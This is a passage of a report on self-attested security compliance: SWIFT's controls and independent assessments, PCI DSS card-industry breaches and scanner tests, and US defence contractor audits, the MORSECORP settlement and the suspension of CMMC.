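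The controls were only one of several things that changed after 2016. SWIFT also introduced tools for spotting fraud:

- **Daily Validation Reports** list a bank's payments from the previous day and reach it through a separate channel. Malware that alters the bank's own records, as the Bangladesh thieves' malware did, would not affect them.
- **The Payment Controls Service** checks payments before they leave and can hold back any that break the bank's rules or look out of character.
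- **Stop and Recall** lets a bank try to cancel a payment that is already on its way.

Lancaster credited all three with a "real, positive impact" in a press release carried by FF News. The first two are among SWIFT's financial crime products, so SWIFT had a commercial reason to praise them. SWIFT had only recently launched the Payment Controls Service when it published the 2019 report, which says the daily reports had already helped customers catch attempted frauds. The *Annual review 2024* says the service now uses AI to flag suspicious payments and has more than 1,000 customers. That is less than a tenth of the institutions on the network.

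SWIFT also set up a team to investigate attacks and share the technical details with other members without naming the victim. A bank could then search its own computers for the malware used elsewhere. This probably helped members regardless of how many controls they met.

Some thieves may have switched from banks to other targets. North Korean hackers, whom US prosecutors blame for the Bangladesh theft, have since concentrated on cryptocurrency. The FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than the Bangladesh thieves tried to steal. Better security at banks may have encouraged the switch, but cryptocurrency exchanges were attractive targets anyway, and cryptocurrency payments are much harder to reverse than bank transfers.

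These effects can't be reliably separated. SWIFT applied the controls to all its members while also introducing the tools and sharing intelligence, so no comparable group of banks went without the controls. The whole package probably made theft over SWIFT harder, but the record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from requiring members to attest.

### Thefts and penalties after 2017

Several cases from the programme's early years show what attestation could and could not have prevented.

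In May 2018, hackers stole about $10 million from Banco de Chile through fraudulent SWIFT transfers while its staff were dealing with a virus the hackers had released, which disabled thousands of the bank's computers. Members had until the end of 2018 to meet all the mandatory controls, so the bank could have truthfully declared a serious gap. Banco de Chile is one of the largest banks in its country, and the theft falls within the period of SWIFT's threat report, so "smaller" in that report probably includes banks that are small only by the standards of global payments.

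The theft from Bank of Valletta, in Malta, is a better test because it took place in February 2019, six weeks after the compliance deadline. Hackers sent about €13 million to accounts in four foreign jurisdictions. The bank noticed when it reconciled its international payments, and shut down its branches, cash machines and website to contain the attack. US prosecutors later charged three North Koreans over a series of bank thefts that used fraudulent SWIFT messages, and listed a bank in Malta among the targets.

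Nobody has published what Bank of Valletta had attested, and SWIFT keeps attestations confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the bank claimed a control it lacked, admitted to a gap, or met every control and was robbed anyway. Those possibilities have very different implications for the scheme.

In India's largest case, which Punjab National Bank disclosed in February 2018, employees at a Mumbai branch had used SWIFT to send other banks unauthorised guarantees for a jeweller's loans, a fraud of nearly $2 billion. They had not entered the guarantees in the bank's main accounting system, which had no automatic link to SWIFT. The programme's controls were written mainly to stop outsiders. Those closest to this problem, on back-office connections and unusual transactions, were still advisory in 2018, so a bank could have attested truthfully and still been open to the same fraud.

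The Reserve Bank of India responded with its own requirements, including a deadline for linking the two systems. In March 2019 it announced fines on 36 banks totalling 710 million rupees (about $10 million) for failing to carry out its instructions on SWIFT-related controls. The average fine, around $280,000, was small for a bank. But an authority with legal powers was publicly penalising banks for missing controls before a theft had occurred, and SWIFT's own programme has no equivalent.

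A more recent case in Uganda appears to have been outside the programme's scope. In 2025, prosecutors charged finance ministry officials over roughly $15 million that the central bank had paid to companies in Japan and Britain instead of two development lenders. The alleged fraud took place at the ministry, before the central bank received the instructions. Securing the central bank's SWIFT terminals would not have helped, because the bank was carrying out what looked like a legitimate order from its customer.

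SWIFT has tried to get more supervisors to act as India's did by giving them access to an application that shows which of their institutions have no valid attestation, do not meet a mandatory control or lack an independent assessment. The National Bank of Belgium reported in 2023, and again a year later, that supervisors were using the data less than the overseers had expected. Part of the difficulty was deciding whom to give access to in countries with several supervisors. Supervisors' limited use of the data also weakens SWIFT's main sanction, which relies on them.

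### Why SWIFT began requiring a second opinion

Until 2021, Harbour's security team could judge its own work. The team might misunderstand a control, overlook a server or feel pressure to report good news. A counterparty reading the attestation could not tell how carefully it had been prepared.

When SWIFT announced the first results in January 2018, it promised further measures that year to assure the quality of attestations. It then required every member to have an independent assessment by the end of 2020, but brought back the option of self-assessment for that year, according to its *CSP Update v2021* slides. The requirement took effect in 2021.

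SWIFT's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022) says the reason for independent assessment is to ensure the "veracity of attestations". SWIFT's guidance page *Independent assessment* says more mildly that the aim is to "further enhance the accuracy" of what members declare. Neither mentions any member that had attested falsely, and SWIFT may have been acting on a general worry rather than particular cases.

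A member can still submit an attestation based only on its own assessment, but SWIFT treats such an attestation as non-compliant and may report the member to its supervisor. The change therefore removed the main attraction of self-attestation, which was that a member could satisfy SWIFT without involving anyone else.

### How independent the assessment is

Harbour can use internal assessors, an outside firm or a combination of the two, and SWIFT considers all of these equally valid. Internal assessors can come from the audit department, the risk department or a team put together for the purpose, as long as they are independent of the security staff who run the controls. The assessors must have experience of assessing security against a recognised standard, and the person leading them must hold a relevant professional qualification.

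About half of the members with an independent assessment in 2023 used internal assessors, according to the National Bank of Belgium. Because some other members had not attested or been assessed, only around 40% of all members had an outside firm check their controls that year.

Internal assessors know the bank's systems and cost less, which matters to a small member. But they share an employer with the people they are checking, and it may not welcome a bad result. SWIFT advises members to give internal assessors a separate reporting line. Outside firms also have a conflict of interest, since the member chooses and pays them and can pick a different firm next year.

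The check is fairly light. According to SWIFT's 2022 article, the assessor reviews the existing controls and how well they work, and confirms that they support the member's compliance. The article says this is "not an audit, so it involves less cost and time". However, Marianne Demarchi, a SWIFT executive, described the programme differently to Eurofi (2025), saying it requires "mandatory controls and audits at each endpoint".

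SWIFT's *Perform an Independent Assessment* also allows members to reuse an assessment once, the following year, if the assessor agrees, the member's systems have not changed significantly and the new version of the framework adds nothing that the earlier assessment did not cover. An assessment from one July could therefore support an attestation that counterparties are still reading almost two years later.

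The quality of assessments varied. Members complained that some assessments grew beyond their intended scope and cost more than planned. The National Bank of Belgium attributed these problems mainly to inconsistent work by assessors and a lack of standard reports. In mid-2023 SWIFT began certifying assessors, who must pass an exam and accept monitoring by SWIFT, but members can still choose an uncertified assessor.

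The share of attesters with an independent assessment fell from 96% in 2022 to 91% in 2024, which may reflect a new exemption rather than declining interest among members. From the 2023 version onwards, users that only receive messages don't need an assessment if they let SWIFT block them from sending any, though they still have to attest. About 1,100 users, or 9% of the membership, might qualify, enough to account for the whole decline if SWIFT counts them as unassessed.

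### Whether the assessments made attestations more accurate

The share of members declaring full compliance did not drop once someone else began to check. The National Bank of Belgium reported that compliance in 2022 was in line with 2021 and with 2020, when members could still assess themselves. If members had been greatly exaggerating their compliance, the share should have dropped. Perhaps most of the earlier attestations were accurate, but assessors may also have been lenient, or may have found many gaps that members closed before attesting.

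Deloitte's experience supports the last of these explanations. The firm carried out more than 200 assessments in 2025 and says that 80% of large financial institutions failed at first. After they fixed the problems it identified, only 10% still failed. Deloitte writes on its website that the 80% did not comply with "any assessed controls", but this probably means that they missed at least one, since large banks are unlikely to have failed them all.

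Deloitte sells these assessments, so it has an interest in making them sound necessary. Its clients may also differ from other members, and some of the failures probably came from recent changes to the framework. Even so, these institutions had been attesting for years, and outside assessors found gaps at most of them. An attestation filed after a bank had fixed its gaps would show full compliance and omit the failure a few months earlier.

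The initial fall in thefts can't be credited to the independent assessments. The run of years without a reported fraudulent message began in January 2021, when most of the attestations in force were still self-assessed. Members had until the end of that year to submit their first independently assessed attestation, though some may have tightened their security earlier in preparation.

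## Payment cards: a security standard enforced through contracts

Long before SWIFT required independent assessments, the payment card companies made the largest firms that handle card numbers hire outside assessors. They let most shops assess themselves, with an automated scan as a partial check. Thieves have since robbed companies that had passed a full assessment. Researchers have also tested the scans on a website they had deliberately filled with security flaws.

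### Why rival card brands share a standard

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB compete, but many shops take several of their cards at the same till. A thief who breaks into that till can steal every brand's card numbers. If each brand set its own rules, a shop would have to follow several rulebooks for one machine, and a brand that was much stricter than its rivals might lose shops to them. In 2006 the five brands formed the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council to manage common rules, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

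The council's main rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its 12 requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over the internet, limiting which employees can see them, logging access and testing systems regularly. The version in force until March 2024 divided the 12 requirements into 252 detailed control requirements, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

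The council writes the standard, and the brands enforce it through contracts. Suppose a shop called Mill Books takes card payments through Harbour Bank. Harbour is the **acquirer**, the bank that collects card payments for a shop. The customer's bank, which supplied the card, is the **issuer**. Visa and Mastercard have agreements with both banks but usually none with the shop. They require Harbour to comply with PCI DSS and to make its merchants comply, so Harbour writes that duty into its contract with Mill Books. If the shop can't show that it complies, Harbour can close its account, and the shop can no longer take cards.

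When thieves steal card numbers from Mill Books, the issuers pay to replace the cards and usually refund customers for fraudulent purchases. The shop would otherwise have little financial reason to prevent those losses, so the brands run recovery programmes that let issuers claim back some of the money. A brand charges the acquirer, which normally passes the bill on to the merchant under their contract. Brands impose fines in the same way. If Mill Books goes bankrupt, its acquirer, Harbour, may have to cover the cost, so Harbour has a reason to check the shop's security before a theft.

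### How merchants show that they comply

The checks depend mainly on how many card transactions a merchant handles. Each brand or acquirer can set its own thresholds, but Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, give levels that roughly match most of them:

| Level | Card transactions a year | On-site assessment by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Required |
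| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Required or optional |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million | Not required |
| 4 | Under 20,000 | Not required |

For an on-site assessment, the merchant hires a firm from the council's approved list. The assessor interviews employees and checks how the merchant has set up its networks and databases and whether it has installed software updates. The result is a Report on Compliance, which the merchant sends to its acquirer.

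Smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire with a fixed set of answers to each question, which is the card industry's form of self-attestation. They must also pass a quarterly scan, in which an approved company's software checks their website over the internet for known weaknesses. Most online merchants are small enough to need only the questionnaire and the scan.

Companies that process payments for merchants must also comply. Visa publishes a list of those that have, so a shop can check a processor before choosing it. That gives counterparties more information than SWIFT's members originally had, although the list shows only that a processor passed, not which controls the assessor examined.

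### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland was the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, according to Electronic Payments International, and handled about 100 million transactions a month. Its assessor certified it as compliant in April 2008, and intruders got into its payment-processing system in May.

Heartland disclosed the breach on 20 January 2009. According to a court document cited in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*, hackers stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and the supermarket chain Hannaford combined.

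Heartland had passed its assessment in each of the previous five years. It said in a statement quoted in *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) that none of the assessments had revealed major problems and that it had changed nothing significant between the April certification and the break-in. Assessors normally keep their reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Heartland's assessors had examined the systems the intruders used. Passing an assessment proves compliance only at that moment and "for the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked", according to a 2015 Verizon report quoted by Digital Transactions.

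In March 2009 Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, along with RBS WorldPay, another processor that had suffered a large breach. Heartland could keep processing Visa payments under extra conditions, and would be on probation for two years after passing a new assessment. It passed within weeks and announced that Visa would restore it to the list on 4 May, in a press release reproduced by Dissent (2009) in *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List of PCI DSS Validated Service*. Like SWIFT, Visa did not disconnect a large member that many others relied on.

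Heartland also had to compensate the banks that had issued the stolen cards. Visa announced a settlement worth up to $60 million and later reported that more than 97% had accepted. The parties included KeyBank and Heartland Bank, which gave the processor access to Visa's network, so the settlement followed the chain of contracts. If at least half of the 130 million numbers were from Visa cards that Heartland had handled, the payment came to less than a dollar a card.

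### Target

Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told Congress that the retailer obtained its certification in September 2013. Thieves entered its network on 12 November. The fullest public account of the breach is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's staff compiled from press reports and outside experts' analyses while Target was still investigating.

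The thieves started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. They tricked someone there into opening an infected email and stole the firm's login details. The theft happened at least two months before the breach, so the thieves may already have had the details when Target received its certificate.

The thieves used Fazio's account to reach Target's tills. By 30 November they had infected most of the tills with malware that copied card details from a till's memory before the till sent them for processing. Target's security software raised urgent alerts as the thieves installed programs to send out the stolen data, but the company's staff did not act on them. Target told Congress that it learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Department of Justice contacted it.

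On 19 December Target confirmed that thieves had taken details of about 40 million cards. In January it said they had also stolen the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million customers. Target later reported breach costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

PCI DSS covers the systems that handle card data and others that could affect their security. It required multi-factor login for remote access to the payment network. Fazio logged in to a billing system that was technically unrelated to the tills, and a former Target manager said the company rarely required multi-factor login from its minor contractors. Target may have complied with the rule even though the login the thieves used was protected only by a password.

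The committee's staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. If so, the assessor may have wrongly assumed that the barrier between the billing system and the tills worked. A similar mistake would undermine SWIFT's secure zones, because both schemes apply their strictest controls only on one side of a barrier.

### How long companies stay compliant

Visa attributed the Heartland breach to the processor letting its security lapse after it passed its assessment. Figures from Verizon, which sells PCI assessments as well as phone services, suggest that such lapses are common. Verizon publishes the share of companies that meet every requirement at an interim assessment, several months before their yearly one. Nearly all of these companies had passed a full assessment before, so the figure shows how many had kept their controls working.

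| Year | Companies meeting every requirement | Average share of controls not in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Compliance rates were even lower before 2015. Verizon's 2015 report put the interim failure rate at 80%, down from 88.9% and 92.5% in the two years before. The 14.3% compliance rate for 2023 is the latest figure, and Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks*, updated after the standard's newest controls took effect, still cites it.

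The fall to 14.3% may have been less severe than it looks. The data come from draft reports by assessors at six firms, including Verizon, and the number of requirements they checked implies only about 65 reports in 2023 and 35 in 2022. Verizon had been adding about 400 a year before the pandemic, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. In a sample of 65, 14.3% is about nine companies, so even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. Verizon also suggests that companies were busy preparing for a new version of the standard.

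The average company in 2023 still had more than 95% of its controls in place. Most companies that fell short were missing only a few controls, as was probably true of many SWIFT members. The requirement companies met least often was regular security testing, which only 47.6% met in full. One company in five could not show that it had run all four of the past year's external scans.

These companies had all hired outside assessors, so Verizon's figures can't show how well merchants comply when they only assess themselves.

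### Whether any breached company was compliant

The card industry usually responds to cases like Heartland and Target by saying that the company was no longer compliant when it was breached. At a security conference after the Heartland breach, a Visa speaker said that Heartland had validated its compliance but that "the lack of ongoing vigilance" had left it vulnerable, as quoted in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*. In 2017, Verizon said that no victim of the card breaches it had investigated had been fully compliant at the time, Information Security Buzz reported.

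The claim that no compliant company has been breached is false if "compliant" means holding a valid certificate, because Target was certified two months before its breach. The industry means that every breached company had at least one control that was not working on the day of the breach. That may well be true, but investigators would struggle to find a counterexample.

A typical company would be missing about 11 of the 252 required controls, since an average of 4.5% are not in place. A thorough investigator will probably find a missing control after a breach, whether or not the thieves exploited the gap. Some requirements are also so broad that a successful theft is evidence of a failure. For example, PCI DSS requires companies to monitor their systems, and Target's staff had ignored alerts. Rich Mogull, founder of the security consultancy Securosis, complained to SC Media that companies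 were certified and then "found non-compliant after the breach", which he took as proof that the certification process was flawed.

Coincidence alone is unlikely to explain Verizon's finding. If thieves were equally likely to succeed against compliant and non-compliant companies, the chance that ten victims would all be non-compliant would be about 0.03% at the 2016 compliance rate of 55.4%, and 21% at the 2023 rate of 14.3%. But investigators almost certainly judged victims by a different standard from other companies, because they knew each victim had been robbed and could work backwards from the theft. Without that difference, a run of non-compliant victims in a year when half of all companies comply would be strong evidence that the controls work.

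A single breach could refute the claim if thieves used an unknown software flaw to rob a company whose controls were all working. But investigators would have to report publicly that the controls were working, and the card brands and the victim's assessor would have little reason to welcome that finding. A fairer test would use security settings that each company's systems had saved automatically before any breach. Reviewers who did not know which companies had been robbed could then judge all of them against the same list of controls.

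Comparing compliance rates is more informative, because the result could count against the standard. In 2010 Verizon found that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant than others, according to Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010). Hindsight could have affected this result too, and compliant companies may be more careful in general. The result is still reasonable evidence that companies that meet the standard have a lower risk of theft.

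Even if the industry is right, its answer doesn't help a shop choose a processor, because the shop can see whether the processor passed its last assessment but not whether its controls are working today.

### The shop that should have failed

An assessor checks large companies on site, but for most online merchants, the scan is the only part of the process that an outsider carries out. Rahaman and colleagues tested how well these scans detect problems.

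The researchers built a website called BuggyCart from OpenCart, a free program that merchants use to run online shops. Visitors could register, fill a basket and pay, but the payment system was a dummy. The researchers planted 35 security flaws based on PCI DSS and the council's instructions to scanning companies. To keep real customers away, they put the site online only for the scans and never advertised it.

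A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before passing. The six flaws it could not detect concerned how the shop stored data, such as saving customers' card security codes. No external scan can detect such flaws, so a merchant's questionnaire answers are the only check on them.

Rahaman and colleagues then took out paid or trial subscriptions to six scanning services, four of them approved by the council. After each scan they fixed only what the service required and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. All six services eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

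| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's equipment, at a sixth of the price.

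None of the six detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. All six also missed two flaws that let an attacker enter database commands through a login form, a common attack called SQL injection. Such flaws are hard to find from outside. When the researchers tried four general-purpose website scanners on the flaws that the PCI services had missed, only one detected either of the SQL injection flaws.

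All six services detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's instructions treat as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers fix it. Technical difficulty therefore doesn't explain every certificate. Part of the reason may be that a service that fails its customers risks losing them to a more lenient one. Services could also be too strict, as when Scanner 2 made the researchers fix an SQL injection flaw that did not exist.

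Six services are too few to judge the whole market, since the council had approved 97 scanning companies at the time. The researchers said they could not conclude that approved services were better than unapproved ones. The tests date from 2019, and scanners may have improved since.

The researchers then examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using their own scanner, which checked only for 17 flaws that it could test without disrupting a working site. It found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites. Of all the sites, 86% had at least one flaw that the merchant should have had to fix before passing, and 43% had at least two such flaws.

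One flaw, found on 63% of the sites, accounts for much of the 86%. These sites loaded scripts (small programs that run in a visitor's browser) from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them. More immediate dangers were rarer. The scanner found that 14% of sites handled sensitive information without encryption, 9% ran remote-login software with known weaknesses, and 5% had a database open to the internet.

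The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because merchants need to pass one to keep their accounts, but they could not confirm it. Some sites may never have had a scan, or their banks may not have read the results. The 86% therefore measures how many sites broke the rules, and only part of it is the scanning companies' fault.

### Self-assessment under the current version

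The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, still lets most merchants assess themselves, but 51 additional requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Several deal with altered scripts, which thieves used in 2018 to capture card details from 380,000 transactions on an airline's website. Companies must now list and authorise every script on their payment pages and watch for changes.

The council then relaxed those rules for many of the merchants that assess themselves. In January 2025 it removed the script controls from the questionnaire for online shops that leave all card processing to another company. These shops must instead confirm that their sites are not susceptible to script attacks that could affect their online sales systems. A small shop may find that broad statement harder to judge than a list of specific steps.

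A more recent change affects merchants that need a full assessment. One questionnaire covers the whole standard. The shorter ones leave out many requirements, and only merchants that meet certain conditions can use them. The council used to tell larger merchants to work out with their assessors whether meeting those conditions also let them leave requirements out of a full assessment, and many did so. It revised that guidance on 31 August 2026, according to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*. Merchants that relied on the old wording may now have to show their assessors controls that nobody outside the company has checked.

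## US defence contractors: self-attested security and what audits found

The US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025) buys from tens of thousands of companies, many of which keep engineering drawings and other sensitive military information on their own computers. The department sets security rules for those computers as a condition of doing business. For years it accepted contractors' own statements that they complied. When its inspector general tested the controls at nine contractors, it found gaps at all of them.

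### The contract clause and the score

The rules reach contractors through DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause from the department's purchasing rulebook. The clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt a list of controls from NIST, the federal standards agency. They must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants to investigate. Contractors must include the same clause in their contracts with any subcontractor that will handle covered defense information.

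The NIST list, called SP 800-171, has 110 controls in the version the department uses. They cover mostly the same topics as SWIFT's, including multi-factor login, software updates, logging and physical security. A contractor can substitute an equally effective measure if the department approves it first. NIST replaced this version in 2024, but the department ordered contractors to keep following it, as ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation* describes.

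Since November 2020, contractors have also had to score themselves and post the score in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one point for each control it lacks, depending on how much damage the gap could do. With few exceptions, a partly implemented control counts as missing. A company with none of the controls would score -203.

The score can be up to three years old, and the rule set no minimum. A company could therefore win a contract with a low score, although posting one meant admitting that it had not done what the clause required. The Defense Department can see its suppliers' scores in the database, but contractors can't look up their own suppliers' scores and have to ask for them.

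### What the inspector general found in 2019

In June 2018, before the scores existed, the Secretary of Defense asked the inspector general whether contractors were protecting sensitive information. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 whose contracts had expired, involved no sensitive information, or required it to stay on government systems, and added a company whose weaknesses they had reported earlier. One of these ten turned out to use government equipment, so the auditors could test only nine companies' own controls, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019).

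The auditors interviewed managers and engineers, examined how the systems were set up and checked the buildings. At seven companies they also compared two network scans, taken two to four months apart, to see whether the company had fixed the flaws found in the first. The other two companies did not scan for flaws.

| Weakness | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Inadequate locking of idle sessions or after failed logins | 8 |
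| No multi-factor login on some or all computers | 7 |
| Passwords too short | 7 |
| Known flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
| Data on USB drives and other removable media not protected | 6 |
| Activity logs not properly produced or reviewed | 3 |
| Staff access not matched to their duties | 3 |
| No scanning for flaws | 2 |
| Inadequate physical security | 2 |
| Security incidents not tracked | 1 |
| No oversight of the outside firm protecting the network | 1 |

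All nine contractors had gaps in multi-factor login when the auditors began, and two closed them during the audit. One company's first scan found 638 flaws, of which 432 remained two months later, including 37 rated critical. Another had not fixed a flaw even though a solution had been available since 2011. A small contractor said multi-factor login was a financial hardship, and it let idle computers stay unlocked for an hour because employees had complained about retyping their passwords.

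The figures for passwords and for locking idle sessions overstate how many companies broke the rules. NIST's list sets no minimum password length and no time limit for idle sessions, so the auditors compared contractors with stricter standards that applied only to the department's own systems. Missing multi-factor login and unfixed flaws were clearer failures, because the list requires contractors to use multi-factor login and to fix flaws.

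The audit also covered only nine companies, which the auditors did not choose at random, so it can't be used to estimate what share of contractors had gaps. In a random sample, nine failures out of nine would suggest that at least about 70% of similar contractors had gaps. The audit does show that serious gaps could persist at companies that had accepted the clause.

The department's purchasing offices had mostly not checked their contractors' security. A lawyer for one Navy command thought that a contractor's own certification was sufficient oversight and that the command had no contractual right to check. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors were fully compliant because they had written plans to fix their weaknesses. Auditors had found in 2017 that one of the two lacked full multi-factor login, and it still lacked it in November 2018. The department did not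 know which of its contracts involved sensitive information, so it could not have made a complete list of companies to inspect.

The 2020 scoring rule gave purchasing offices scores to check, but it did not apply to existing contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) warned that weaknesses at companies and universities with older contracts could therefore go unnoticed.

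Health care had a similar problem. US law requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to analyse the risks to patients' electronic records, but does not require outside certification of the result. The health department's Office for Civil Rights audited some of them in 2016 and 2017. Of those it checked for this analysis, only 14% of health-care providers and insurers and 17% of contractors had substantially done it.

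### MORSECORP's score

The scores allowed a company's own assessment to be compared with an outsider's. MORSECORP, a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. On 21 January 2021 it posted a score of 104, six points below the maximum.

In May 2022 MORSECORP hired a consultant to look for gaps in its security. The consultant reported on 27 July that the company's score was -142 and that only about 22% of the controls were fully in place, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025). MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the database for almost 11 more months.

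Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that Kevin Berich, the company's head of security, alerted the government. In January 2023 he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has billed it dishonestly. The government argued that MORSECORP had sought payment under contracts whose security terms it knew it was not meeting. Prosecutors subpoenaed the company in March 2023, and it corrected its score to 57 in June. By May 2024 an outside assessor had given it the maximum score of 110.

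MORSECORP admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million, half of it restitution. Berich received $851,000 of that, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company also paid about $199,000 towards his legal costs. A spokesperson told SC Media that the settlement concerned past allegations and that the company now met all the requirements.

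A score of -142 can overstate how exposed a company is, because partly finished controls earn no points. Of the consultant's 72 proposed plans for closing the gaps, 28 concerned only documentation, but the other 44 needed technical work. The admitted facts don't establish that anyone lied in January 2021; the company may have badly misjudged its own security. But from July 2022 it had a much lower score from its own consultant and did not report it. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act over a contractor's failure to correct its score after an outside assessment.

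The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data from MORSECORP, so a scheme that examines attestations only after a theft would probably have missed this one.

### When a false attestation pays

Suppose a company can avoid a cost C by claiming to have controls that it lacks. There is a chance q that someone discovers the false claim and the company is penalised, in which case it loses L. L includes fines, legal fees and lost business. If the company cares only about money and is neutral about risk, a false attestation pays when

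C > q × L

To deter the company from lying, q must therefore be greater than C divided by L. If the controls would cost $20 million and the company would lose $60 million if caught, the chance of being caught must exceed one in three. At a one in five chance, the expected loss would be $12 million, so the company could expect to save $8 million by lying.

Occasional audits fall far short of that. The inspector general visited ten of 12,075 companies, about one in 1,200. If such a visit were the only way to be caught, L would have to be about $24 billion to deter a company from saving $20 million. Few companies have that much to lose. A company worth $30 million can't lose more than that, so its chance of being caught would have to exceed two in three to deter it from the same saving.

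Employees can raise q with far less work than auditors, because they already know which controls are missing. Someone who brings a successful case under the False Claims Act receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich. When he sued, the department had held MORSECORP's score for two years, and nothing in the public record suggests that it had doubted the score.

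Nobody has published how much MORSECORP saved by not having the required controls in place. If it saved $600,000 and lost about $4.8 million, counting only the settlement and Berich's legal costs, the chance of being caught would have had to exceed one in eight for non-compliance to lose money on average. Including MORSECORP's own legal fees and any lost contracts would lower that threshold. The company also had to put the controls in place eventually, so it gained only from the delay.

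The condition is of little use for honest mistakes, because a company that believes its own score isn't deciding whether a false one is worth the risk. Fear of a penalty might make the company check more carefully, but it might also discourage it from hiring a consultant who could find something it would have to report. A scheme can reduce this discouragement by treating companies that report gaps promptly more leniently than those that hide them.

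The False Claims Act also works only where the government is paying. An AI company that made a false declaration to an industry body would not face the Act's penalties if no government contract depended on the declaration. The body would have to write penalties into its own contracts and find another way to encourage insiders to come forward.

### Certification, and why the department suspended it

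An outside assessor can catch a false attestation before the Department of Defense awards the contract, which keeps the contractor from profiting from it, so deterrence depends less on a heavy penalty years later. The department launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to introduce these checks. SecurityWeek reports that the department later cut the program from five levels to three.

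| Level | Information it protects | Controls | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The 110 on the NIST list | Outside assessor every three years for most contracts, self-assessment for the rest |
| 3 | Sensitive information that state hackers are likely to target | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors every three years |

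A senior official at the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. At Level 2 the department wanted proof that contractors had implemented the controls it had required since 2017, and it added no new ones. Contractors would choose and pay their own assessors, as large merchants do in the card industry. A company could pass provisionally with 88 points if it had all of the most important controls in place, but it had to close the remaining gaps within 180 days.

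Self-assessments under the new rules began on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were due to become a general condition for new Level 2 contracts a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended that second phase and set up a task force to review the program within 60 days, according to Holland & Knight (2026) and other law firms. Under a companion memo, purchasing officials must remove outside and government assessments from new solicitations (Byte Back, 2026). In September the department made the suspension a binding order, which will be harder to reverse, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026).

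The task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In the meantime, contractors must meet the NIST list and assess themselves, and the department can send its own assessors. Most contractors' scores are still self-assessed, more than seven years after the 2019 audit.

Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* points out that inaccurate scores still expose companies to liability under the False Claims Act, perhaps more than before now that self-assessment is the main check.

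### The case against outside assessment

The department suspended the requirement because of its cost to small suppliers. Davies said the program's bureaucracy drove many of them away from military work, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. If a specialist manufacturer leaves, the department loses a supplier and gains no security from the controls the company would have adopted.

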